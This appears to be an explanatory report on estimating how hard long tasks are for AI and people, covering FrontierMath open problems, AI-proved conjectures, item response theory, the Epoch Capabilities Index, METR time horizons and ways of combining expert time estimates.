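Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer program can check. The pilot had 14 problems, and the set grew to 50 in July 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that the mathematicians who contributed problems to the pilot also judged how hard and how important they were. The table compares the pilot's range with the judgements for one problem, which is to find large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) without a certain property. The judgements for that problem come from an archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*.

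| Judgement | Range in the pilot | Hypergraph problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians who have made a serious attempt | 2–4 to 50–100 | 5–10 |
| Time to solve | 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years | 1–3 months |
| Importance of a solution | Moderately interesting to breakthrough | Moderately interesting |
| Chance that the problem is solvable as stated | Target of at least 80% | 95–99% |

"Time to solve" means how long the most suitable mathematician in the world, working full time, would need for a 50% chance of success. That mathematician is far stronger than METR's contractors, so a task rated at three months on this scale is harder than one rated at three months on METR's. The hypergraph page specifies only "an expert human", which could mean someone much slower.

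The contributors generally warned that their time guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks the wide spread of the guesses still carries some information. That is reasonable for the extremes, because the midpoint of the longest range is about 140 times that of the shortest. But if individual guesses are off by a factor of ten, nobody can use them to tell a three-month problem from a one-year problem.

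The number of serious attempts is probably more reliable, but it counts people instead of hours. If the five to ten people who tried the hypergraph problem spent 100 hours each, the T/3 rule puts the mean above roughly 170 to 330 hours, or one to two months, which fits the guess in the table. If they spent 20 hours each, the lower limit falls to a week or two. Asking contributors how long each attempt lasted would make the count much more useful.

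Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines a breakthrough as a result that the median mathematician would want to know about, but such a result isn't necessarily especially hard to reach. The lowest tier guards against neglected problems by requiring that each problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution that its programs could accept. Those problems have no finite human solution time, so the set has no meaningful average time.

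The hypergraph problem was the first that AI solved. Its contributor, Will Brian, had posed it with Paul Larson in 2019, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that the two had tried several times and failed. Brian had wondered about the approach that GPT-5.4 Pro took, but it "seemed hard to work out". So solving the problem may have required persistence in carrying out a known idea rather than a new idea. This doesn't test the guess of one to three months, because no person has carried out the approach.

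Epoch AI later removed the problem as not notable enough, and said the AI's solution had nothing to do with the removal. Bloom, who is on the benchmark's editorial board, expects that some difficulty ratings will also need adjusting if solutions prove simpler than expected. Such corrections may be right, but evaluators should also keep the original ratings, because if they lower a rating whenever an AI succeeds, no AI can ever be recorded as solving a hard problem.

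### Two famous conjectures

Neglect can't explain why the two best-known conjectures in complexity theory that AI proved in autumn 2026 had stayed unsolved. The table compares them with the spanning-tree problem and the letter, counting each recorded year as 2,000 hours of full-time work.

| Problem | Years open | Recorded work | Lower limit on mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 | Seven years by one expert, on related questions | 4,700 hours |
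| VP ≠ VNP | About 47 | A long research programme, hours unknown | Unknown |
| Minimum spanning trees | Decades | About two years by one expert | 1,300 hours |
| Letter of 1809 | 217 | Apparently almost none | None |

The oldest problem in the table was by far the easiest. The limits for the others are rough because each counts only one person's hours, though many more people worked on these problems.

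Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, proposed in 2002, is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI released an AI proof of it on October 6, 2026. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, said that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). So the problem did need a new construction, as experts had supposed. But many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture, which gave them less reason to spend years trying to prove it.

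People were also still making progress. Dor Minzer of MIT had studied related questions for seven years, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), and had recently proved a weaker statement related to the conjecture with two students. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof led the three to rush out their result. An expert starting from that result might have needed much less than 24 years to prove the conjecture, but nobody can now find out how much less.

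VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds and subtracts certain products of the entries, while the permanent only adds them. Computers can find determinants quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the proof that Anthropic released on November 23. OpenAI released another proof the same day.

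Mathematicians had built a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, around the question of how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. Aaronson points out that neither proof uses it. Both compress the computation, which is a difficult step, and then finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Because a different approach worked first, the hours spent on the programme measured the difficulty of only one approach.

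Recent progress was a poor guide too. Before October, the best lower bound on the size of that determinant grew as the square of the table's size. OpenAI's October release improved this to the cube, and seven weeks later the November proofs gave a bound that grows faster than any polynomial. Anyone extrapolating from the first two bounds would have expected a long wait for the third.

Experts' forecasts about AI have gone out of date just as quickly. In July 2026 Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, expected AI breakthroughs over the next year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects. A proof of VP ≠ VNP is neither, because it shows that no small computation exists. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls thinking in October that a new method for multiplying matrices would either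 be improved soon or come to look optimal. It hadn't occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal, which OpenAI did within about five weeks.

Experts now disagree about how soon AI might solve P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Gasarch, Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect an AI solution soon. Aaronson asked whether one might come next week or in a year, and answered that nobody knows. The recent record favours Aaronson's answer, and an evaluator who needs a number should use a range of many years rather than either expert's best guess.

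### What one solved problem shows about autonomy

A solved conjecture proves that an AI can sometimes do such work, but it gives no success rate if people hear about the problem only because the AI solved it. OpenAI's October release covered 372 major problems. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700.

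Even a model with a modest time horizon should solve some problems far longer than that horizon if it makes thousands of attempts. If a model has a 50% horizon of 24 hours and METR's curve, with its average slope, extends to 4,000-hour problems, the model has about a 1.2% chance of solving each one, so 3,700 attempts would yield more than 40 solutions. Nobody knows whether the curve holds at that length, but the example shows why one solved 4,000-hour problem doesn't imply a 4,000-hour horizon.

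A fixed list of problems, chosen in advance, does give a success rate. In the main test of FrontierMath Erdős, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and four other models resolved none. If the 68 are typical of similar problems, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

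Evaluators can also rerun a problem after an AI first solves it. When Epoch AI gave the hypergraph problem to other models four times each, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in two. These rates cover only one problem, chosen because an AI had already solved it, so they are probably higher than the rates for similar problems.

A claim about autonomy also depends on how much people contributed. Astra resolved its two Erdős conjectures alone, in 15 and 16 hours, which is good evidence that it can work unsupervised for that long when a computer can check the answer. By contrast, in August 2026 a team using AI solved one of the harder problems in Epoch AI's set, finding a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first credited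 the solution to humans, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but didn't work alone.

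## Ranking tasks by which AI models solve them

Without human times, evaluators can still compare how hard tasks are by running many AI models on them. A task that only the strongest models solve is probably harder than one that nearly all models solve. A model-relative scale gives each task a difficulty score based on which models solve it. It can cover tasks too long for anyone to time, because running a model usually costs far less than hiring a person.

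### How results become difficulties

Success rates alone would give a misleading ranking, because evaluators rarely run every model on every task. If only the strongest models attempt a task, its success rate can be high even though the task is hard. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. AI evaluators often use this version:

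P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. The slope a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when the slope is 1 and 88% when the slope is 2.

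METR's time-horizon curve uses the same formula, where θ is the logarithm of the horizon, b is the logarithm of the human time, and a is β.

For example, suppose every slope is 1, and model A solves task X 50% of the time and task Y 20% of the time. A's odds on Y are one to four, so Y is ln 4, or 1.39 units, harder than X. Model B solves X 80% of the time, so B's ability is 1.39 units above A's, and B should solve Y half the time. If B actually solves Y 60% of the time, no set of abilities and difficulties fits all four results exactly, so the evaluator's software looks for the set that makes the results most likely.

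The same calculation works for hundreds of tasks, even with many gaps in the data. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to five collections of tasks using results for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them the same. Evaluators therefore fix two points by convention, much as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, a task with a difficulty of 4 is not twice as hard as one with a difficulty of 2.

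### Tasks that every model fails or every model solves

If every model fails a task, a higher difficulty b always makes those failures more likely, so the best estimate of b is infinity. If every model always solves it, the best estimate is negative infinity. Infinite estimates can be common among very hard problems. For example, GPT-6 Astra's repeated runs on 61 Erdős conjectures, used alone, give finite difficulty estimates for only the three conjectures it resolved in some runs but not others.

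Software often gives a number for such tasks anyway, because it penalises extreme values or assumes in advance which values are plausible. The number depends mostly on that penalty or assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a milder form of this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Few models did well on the newest and hardest benchmarks in their data, and they think their method probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem on Cybench by dropping the tasks that no model had solved.

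A task that every model fails still has a lower limit on its difficulty, just as a censored attempt by a person gives a minimum time. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 fails a task 20 times, and the slope is 1. If the attempts are independent, the model's true success rate is below 14% with 95% confidence, which puts the task's difficulty above 3.8.

Repeated attempts by one model are rarely independent, however. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on the same task either all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Twenty failures by one model are therefore weaker evidence than the calculation implies, and a few failures by each of several models would be stronger evidence.

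### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's MCI

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. It treats each benchmark as one item with a difficulty and a slope, and uses a model's score on it in place of the probability of success. Ho and colleagues built the first version from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

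The current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale's zero and unit.

In November 2026 Epoch AI began fitting the index with a method that estimates a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty instead of a single best value (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). It now publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their positions are fixed, so the other models' intervals show only the uncertainty in their positions relative to those two.

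Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. An ARC-AGI score therefore gives a more precise estimate of a model's ability than a WeirdML score if that ability is near 145, but almost no information if it is far above or below.

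The index gives one difficulty to a whole benchmark, so it can't show how hard a particular task is. Estimating that requires fitting the formula to individual tasks, as Liu and colleagues did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also did this for mathematics, fitting a separate difficulty and slope for each question in several benchmarks.

The ECI is mainly used to track progress over periods longer than any single benchmark lasts. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI used it alongside METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and a similar index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the first three, where reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but found no acceleration on the WeirdML index. METR used a similar index, Anthropic's AECI, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration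 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), in November 2026 with their results on longer tasks. Two weeks later, METR compared it with data from OpenAI, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. OpenAI had measured how well 13 of its base models, which are trained only to predict text, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' prediction error had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, but neither the MCI nor the ECI showed a matching change.

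Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason before answering. Models can write at length when they are tested for either index, so both indices reflect that skill as well as skill at predicting the next word. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the related point that large-scale reinforcement learning had raised models' ECI a great deal while hardly changing their prediction error. The explanation is tentative, but it implies that a task's position on a difficulty scale depends partly on how much the evaluator lets each model write, so every model should have the same allowance.

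### Converting difficulty into hours

Linking means converting one scale into another using tasks or models that appear on both. To link a model-relative scale to human time, an evaluator needs tasks with known human times that the models have also attempted.

Suppose a model with an ability of 2 solves a new task 20% of the time, and the slope is 1. Rearranging the formula gives

b = θ + ln((1 − P)/P)/a = 2 + ln 4 ≈ 3.39

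The evaluator then plots difficulty against human time for the timed tasks and finds that this line fits best:

b = 0.5 + 0.9 × log₂(hours)

By this line, a one-hour task has a difficulty of 0.5, and each doubling of human time adds 0.9. The new task has a difficulty of 3.39, so log₂(hours) is (3.39 − 0.5)/0.9, or about 3.2, which gives about 9 hours. The lower limit of 3.8 in the earlier example would correspond to about 13 hours.

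The answer depends heavily on the slope of the line. If each doubling of human time adds only 0.7, the same task takes about 17 hours. The two lines agree at one hour and differ by only 0.6 at eight hours, so a modest number of scattered points might fit either. The gap grows quickly for harder tasks:

| Difficulty | Hours if each doubling adds 0.9 | Hours if each doubling adds 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
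| 3.39 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 69 | 232 | 3.4 |
| 9 | about 700 | about 4,500 | 6.5 |

At a difficulty of 9, the choice of line decides whether the task represents four months of work or more than two years.

#### Linking task by task

In BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues linked difficulty to human time in this way, using METR's first suite of 170 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from model results and found that it accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They then used this relationship to predict human times for tasks outside the suite.

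On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the annotators' time brackets and matched them better than the language models' direct estimates did. On Cybench, 92% of the predictions fell within a factor of two of the first-solve time, much better than METR's own estimates, most of which fell within a factor of four. But the test left out the hardest problems, whose difficulty an evaluator would most want to estimate, and the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation in first-solve times.

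BRIDGE estimated the best model's 50% horizon at about two hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which BRIDGE ranked above Gemini 3 Pro, was 5 hours 20 minutes. Part of the gap may come from how Liu and colleagues fitted their line. They predicted hours from difficulty, while the worked example predicts difficulty from hours and then solves for hours. The two methods agree only if all the points lie exactly on the line.

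Predicting hours directly pulls every estimate towards the average timed task. In the worked example, if the timed tasks average one hour and difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in human time, the direct method gives the new task about 6 hours instead of 9. The lower estimate is sensible for a task from the same pool as the timed ones, because a very difficult task in that pool is often unusually hard for its length. But the method underestimates tasks that an evaluator has chosen because they are long.

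Liu and colleagues also found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven, and present this as independent support. The agreement does provide some support, since they added other benchmarks. But they used METR's human times to set the scale and METR's runs to help fit it, so any error in those times would affect both results.

#### Linking model by model

Ho and colleagues linked the scales through models instead. They compared the models' abilities with METR's time horizons, and got

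horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is ability on their original scale. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-5, at 2.65, a horizon of about 3 hours, against METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. It gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81, about 8 minutes, against METR's 18.

A small error in a model's estimated ability produces a large error in the time horizon, in hours, calculated from it. A difference of 0.2 units in ability doubles the horizon, and the ten best models in the data lay within about 0.2 units of one another.

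Even the unit of time can cause confusion. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in ability to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Those figures match their formula only if a week has 168 hours, but METR's times are working hours. In 40-hour weeks, the interval is about 11 weeks to nearly two and a half years.

### Beyond the longest timed task

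The conversion is less reliable for tasks longer than those used to draw the line. The line is already uncertain near its upper end, because most of the long tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) have estimated rather than measured human times. An evaluator who uses the line to place a 500-hour task is therefore extrapolating from unchecked estimates.

No theory justifies extending the curve beyond the timed range, either. The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike* notes that there is no strong theoretical reason for AI success to follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. It cites an analysis by Alexander Barry in which the logistic curve predicted results left out of the fit at least as well as the alternatives. Nguyen and Fithian have since found curves that predict better, but both analyses covered only tasks in the timed range.

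Curves that look alike within that range can differ greatly outside it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used an online collection of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's curve with one in which the chance of success falls exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. But for a task ten times as long as a model's horizon, METR's curve with its average slope gives a 12% chance of success, while the exponential curve gives 0.1%. So if a model solves a new task 12% of the time, the task's estimated length is ten times the model's horizon under METR's curve but only about three times under the exponential curve.

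### What the relationship looks like on METR's tasks

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 study is the most careful test so far of whether difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to fit a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. They required that the curve never fall as tasks get longer, but otherwise fitted its shape to the data.

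The simpler of their two statistical models replaced METR's straight line with the spline and used the same spline for every AI. The other used item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, which could lie above or below the curve, and allowed related tasks to be hard or easy together. It also accounted for how one AI's repeated runs on a task tend to have the same outcome.

To compare the two spline models with the straight line, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks and split the families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and used it to predict the results in the fifth. Both spline models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three curves nearly coincided.

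The spline was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. In that range, converting difficulty into hours barely works, because a task with a given difficulty might take a person 3 minutes or 25. An AI with a 15-minute horizon was also only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, at every task length plotted.

Rescaling the AIs' abilities to fit METR's chart gave horizons almost identical to METR's published ones, and closer to them than the horizons from the paper's own spline. METR's straight line may therefore track ability relative to other models, with human time providing little more than a label for the axis. The trend would still be real, but a tenfold rise in the horizon would not always represent the same gain in ability.

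#### Checking whether hours are a good label

Nguyen and Fithian propose several checks for expressing AI ability in an outside unit such as hours. The tasks should resemble the real work of interest, and one number for ability and one for difficulty should be enough to predict the results. The unit should mean the same thing for every task, and evaluators should measure it well. It should predict difficulty, and equal steps in the unit should correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

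They tested only the last two requirements and assumed the rest. Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole suite, but the flat stretch shows that difficulty does not rise evenly with human time. Many of the human times are estimates, which leaves a serious gap in the assumption about measurement. If the people who made those estimates judged length partly by how hard a task seemed, the link between human time and difficulty would look stronger than it is.

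Their checks could also help with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue past 30 hours, the length of the longest task. It could flatten again, for instance if a 500-hour project consists mainly of 100-hour projects that a model can do separately, or become steeper if long projects need a kind of planning that shorter ones don't. An evaluator could find out by adding a few tasks of 50 to 200 hours with measured times and plotting their difficulties before extending the line, since extending it first would hide any such change.

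#### Tasks of equal length

Even where the curve is right on average, tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in difficulty for AI. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this matters most for high success rates. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty for its length, but half of the tasks of that length are two units easier and the other half two units harder. With a slope of 1, the model solves 97% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, which averages to 66%. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. At a 50% success rate, the easier and harder tasks offset each other, so the average stays at 50%.

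Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. That factor seems too high, because METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks of each length, so the spread in difficulty should already make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Still, an evaluator who converts a task's difficulty into a time should give a range for that time. If tasks typically lie one unit above or below the line in the worked example, the converted time will typically be too long or too short by a factor of about 2.2, even if the line is exactly right.

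### Whether the scale gives more than a ranking

Critics argue that these indices can show which of two tasks is harder, but not by how much. The sizes of the gaps come from the formula, which assumes that success rises along a particular S-shaped curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different gaps. On this view, nobody can tell whether a rise in the ECI from 130 to 140 is the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

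The objection is sound, but it matters less for some uses than for others. An evaluator who only wants to rank tasks doesn't need the gaps between them. Neither does one converting difficulty into hours within the range of the timed tasks. If a new task is harder than a timed task of 6 hours and easier than one of 10, stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that order, so the new task still lies between 6 and 10 hours. A flexible curve, such as Nguyen and Fithian's spline, will adapt to whatever gaps the formula produces.

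If a new task ranks above the longest timed task, no timed task sets an upper limit on its estimate in hours, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed gaps in difficulty between tasks. Claims that progress has accelerated also depend on these gaps. Epoch AI's analysis found the acceleration in measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, which have been the focus of much of companies' training. If benchmark makers added more such tests just as models were improving at them, part of the apparent acceleration could come from the choice of tests.

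When all slopes are equal, raising a model's ability by one unit multiplies its odds of success by the same amount on every task. This gives the unit a concrete meaning, though it concerns the odds of passing tests rather than skill in general. The ECI's unit lacks that meaning because its slopes differ. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number and converts it into the score a model should get on each benchmark. Those expected scores are safer for most readers to compare.

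### How the scale changes with the models

A task's estimated difficulty may change when evaluators add next year's models to today's. The new models may be good at different things, which could reverse the order of two tasks. The choice of benchmarks matters too. The ECI ranked Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Opus 4.5, while Liu and colleagues' scale reversed the order, probably because the two used different benchmarks.

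Some of the change is only a shift in zero and unit, which linking can undo. Ho and colleagues' original scale put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while the current ECI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If both scales refer to the same versions, one old unit is about 24 new points (20 / 0.84), and the original GPT-4, which had 1.60 on the old scale, should be at about 125 on the new one. If its new score is far from 125, the change in data or method has altered more than the zero and unit.

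Evaluators can apply the same check to tasks by keeping a fixed group of old tasks and old models in every new fit and looking for tasks whose positions have moved relative to the others. If only a few have moved, they can drop those and use the rest to link the scales. If many have moved, the old and new difficulty estimates measure different things, and evaluators have to redo the link to human time.

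#### When companies train on similar tasks

Training can make a task easier for AI without making it any quicker for a person. Suppose companies start training models on problems like the new task in the worked example, and its estimated difficulty falls from 3.39 to 1.5. The same line would then convert it to about 2 hours instead of 9, although an engineer would need as long as before.

The ECI's data show signs of such specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. WeirdML, where the index showed no acceleration, allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, though it also had only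 about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

An evaluator can reduce the effect of training on similar tasks by keeping the test tasks private and by estimating difficulty only from models released before anyone published tasks like them. Comparing predicted with actual scores will also show which kinds of tasks have become unexpectedly easy. Those kinds need a separate conversion from difficulty to human time, because a single line fitted to all tasks will underestimate the hours for the kinds companies have trained on most.

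Another remedy is to estimate several ability scores for each model instead of one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates four, including "agentic capabilities" and "fluid intelligence". It also places groups of people on each scale. By its estimates, the best models were reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic capabilities in the summer of 2026, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

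The extra detail makes the results less stable. Four of the post's ten runs converged on a second solution, which placed the human groups slightly differently. The dates at which models would overtake those groups shifted by a few months to years. Estimating more abilities also requires more data, and few models have attempted the longest tasks.

### Success on tasks and human labour

A scale based on which models solve each task contains no information about human labour until someone links it to human time. A task can be hard for every model because its instructions are vague or because it requires reading a blurred image, while a person could finish it in a minute. Even an accurate conversion gives only the hours a person would need to do the task, not the hours a person would spend preparing the work for the AI and checking the result. Testing whether horizons inferred from the Epoch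 index match what companies record requires evidence from real work.

In some fields, human time may also be entirely unrelated to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between the two in tasks about understanding videos. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of jobs. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some other property of a task might be a better label than human time.

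In such fields, evaluators can still rank tasks by which models solve them, and the ranking may predict quite well which tasks the next model will solve. But they shouldn't convert the ranking into hours. A line fitted to software tasks would still give a number of hours for a video task or a robot's chore, and readers couldn't tell from that number that the link between ranking and hours doesn't hold there.

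## Combining the estimates and checking them against a few paid experts

An evaluator who has several estimates of how long each long task would take a person can compare and combine them, then pay experts to complete a few of the tasks to see how far off the estimates were. METR's recent work on long tasks uses both estimates and paid attempts. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix to their November 2026 post on TH2. According to Newsroom America, that update also added more open-ended tasks. It is harder to estimate times for these because people first have to agree on what counts as finished.

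Adding more long tasks doesn't make up for weak anchors. With TH1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the error margin for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But most of the 31 tasks still had only estimated times, and the margin would have narrowed about as much if every estimate had been double the true time.

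### Producing separate anchors

The evaluator needs at least two anchors for each task, and different people should produce them without seeing one another's figures. The anchors aren't independent if the experts who judge the whole project also supplied the times for seven of its ten pieces. They also aren't independent if an expert's guess is based on their memory of the old project whose timesheets supply the other anchor.

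The people producing the anchors should all work from the same description of the reference worker, the starting materials and the pass mark.

The anchors also have to all be averages or all be medians. The 138 hours in the earlier subtask example is an average, while experts usually give something closer to a median. The difference is small here because the median for that project is about 131 hours.

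### Combining three anchors

Suppose the same project now has three anchors: 138 hours from adding up subtasks, 80 from experts, and 300 from the records of a similar project. The evaluator should compare them on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate that is twice too long is as wrong as one that is half the true length. On that scale, the average is the geometric mean:

(138 × 80 × 300)^(1/3) ≈ 149 hours

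The ordinary average would be 173, because the 300 raises it more than the 80 lowers it. Using the median of 131 hours for the subtasks changes the geometric mean only to 147. Counting the subtask figure twice, because people timed some of the pieces, gives 146. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to spend long choosing weights for this task.

The gap between 80 and 300, a factor of 3.75, is worth investigating because a few phone calls cost much less than a paid attempt and may reveal that the two figures cover different work. The gap doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. If each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of four of the truth, as METR found for its own estimates, two independent estimates will differ by more than a factor of 3.75 about 39% of the time.

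The recorded project may have included 100 hours on a web interface that the new task doesn't need. Removing those hours lowers the record to 200 hours and the geometric mean to 130. Or the experts may have assumed that the data would arrive clean. The evaluator should then give them the correct description and ask them to estimate again, rather than add a guess to their estimates.

The evaluator should change an anchor only because of a fact about the task, not because it differs from another anchor. Experts who hear that the estimate from the records is 300 hours will probably raise their own, which would make the anchors look closer together even though nobody had learned anything about the task. Keeping the original figures alongside the corrected ones lets readers see what changed and why.

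### Errors that the anchors share

If no such mistake turns up, the estimate stays at 149 hours. The width of the range around it should depend on whether the three anchors tend to be wrong in the same direction.

If n anchors each usually fall within a factor F of the truth, and their errors have a correlation ρ on the logarithmic scale, their geometric mean usually falls within a factor of

F^√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

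With three anchors and F at 4, the middle 80% of plausible times is:

| Correlation between the errors | Factor either way | Range around 149 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 67 to 332 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 48 to 462 |
| 1 | 4 | 37 to 596 |

Three anchors are much better than one if their errors are uncorrelated, but no better if their errors are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of anchors would leave the combined estimate uncertain by a factor of 2.7.

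The correlation is almost certainly above zero, because all three anchors depend on somebody's reading of the same task description. If the description omits a difficult step, the experts and the people listing subtasks will miss it, and the person choosing a comparable project may too. They may also all underestimate how long a newcomer needs to learn the field, or how hard the last few tests are to pass. An evaluator with no data on the correlation would do better to assume 0.5 than zero.

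Shared errors matter even more across a whole set of tasks. ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in each task's human time, and the models' error margins widened by only 14%, because separate errors on many tasks partly cancel. But when all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. Averaging over more tasks can't remove a shared error, and only an outside measurement can reveal it, which is the main reason to pay for baselines.

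### What one paid attempt changes

Suppose an expert now completes the task in 220 hours. METR's usual method would replace the estimates with this figure. That gives a lot of weight to one person's time, which is usually only within a factor of three of the true length.

The alternative is to weight each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread on the log scale. If the anchors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate of 149 hours and the single attempt are about equally precise. The attempt gets 51% of the weight, and the new estimate is about 182 hours, with a range of 83 to 400 instead of 48 to 462.

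The attempt should get more weight than any one of the three estimates, because it is new evidence and they partly repeat one another. Weighting all four equally would give only 164 hours.

The attempt also proves that a person can do the task, which none of the estimates could prove. But if three other experts had stopped after 250 hours without finishing, the median expert would need more than 250 hours, and the combined estimate of 182 hours would be too low.

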